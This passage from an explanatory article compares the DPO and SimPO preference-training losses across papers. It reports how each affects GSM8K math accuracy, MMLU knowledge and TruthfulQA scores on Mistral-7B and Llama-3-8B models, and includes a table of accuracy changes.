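Hybrid-DPO scores best in every row, but it is Yuan and colleagues' own method and depends on a reference already trained with SimPO. An outside group would need to repeat the comparison, preferably giving the other methods the same amount of preference training.

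Even DPO's results changed. In the base setups, the re-run DPO models scored 22.6 and 24.3, above the 21.5 and 22.0 that Meng and colleagues originally published for SimPO. However, with the new recipe, both losses scored lower than before on Arena-Hard for the Mistral base model.

### Mathematics

Chat benchmarks don't show whether preference training has damaged other abilities. The damage is clearest in school mathematics. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, after training with each loss.

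| Starting model | DPO, Meng and colleagues | SimPO, Meng and colleagues | DPO, Yuan and colleagues | SimPO, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | −6.4 | −5.9 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | −0.2 | −5.2 | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B base | −7.7 | −14.8 | +4.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | −18.9 | −18.0 | −1.3 | −3.5 |

DPO did better than SimPO in five of the eight comparisons, and its average was better in both papers. The reference may therefore offer some protection, but how the models are trained and tested matters far more. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 18.9 points after DPO in one paper and 1.3 in the other. Meng and colleagues suggest that the losses they saw may have come from the training data, the hyperparameters or a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. Their later learning-rate experiments, described above, support the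 hyperparameter explanation.

The paper covers nine losses, four with a reference and five without. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy was 68.7% before training. It stayed at 64.6% or higher with the four losses that have a supervised term, none of which uses a reference. It fell to 58.2% or lower with the other five, which are the four losses with a reference and one without.

The losses that preserved mathematical ability also improved chat the least. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 score and GSM8K accuracy is −0.85. It is −0.73 for Llama-3-8B in the base setup, −0.46 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and −0.25 for Mistral-7B in the base setup. On the Llama models, then, moving further toward the chat preferences seems to reduce mathematical ability, whether or not the loss uses a reference. Supervised terms may help mainly by limiting that movement. In *RainbowPO*,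 adding a supervised term to length-normalised DPO lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.4 points.

Better preference data improved both maths and chat performance. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelling the data with ArmoRM instead of PairRM raised DPO's GSM8K accuracy from 49.8% to 54.5% and SimPO's from 50.7% to 55.7%. Their chat scores rose by 8 or 9 points.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and safety

Neither loss had much effect on knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, no DPO or SimPO model's score fell by more than about 1.6 points in the same eight comparisons.

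DPO and SimPO both usually raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SimPO scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, though once by only 0.1 points, and DPO scored higher on the Mistral base model in both papers. On Huang and colleagues' factual questions, however, DPO after one epoch was about 2 points more accurate than SimPO.

Meng and colleagues take the TruthfulQA results as a sign of SimPO's potential for safety, but they say that the method doesn't explicitly consider safety and that UltraFeedback mostly concerns helpfulness. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids misconceptions, which is different from refusing a dangerous request. None of these comparisons tests how the models respond to harmful prompts, so they don't show which loss produces the safer model.

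### What developers have chosen

The losses described earlier from Ai2 and the LFM2 developers both keep a reference and use the length normalisation that SimPO made popular. This is reasonable given the experiments above, where normalisation often helped and replacing the reference with a constant had no consistent effect. But these are only two examples, and a developer may keep the reference simply because the existing code supports it.
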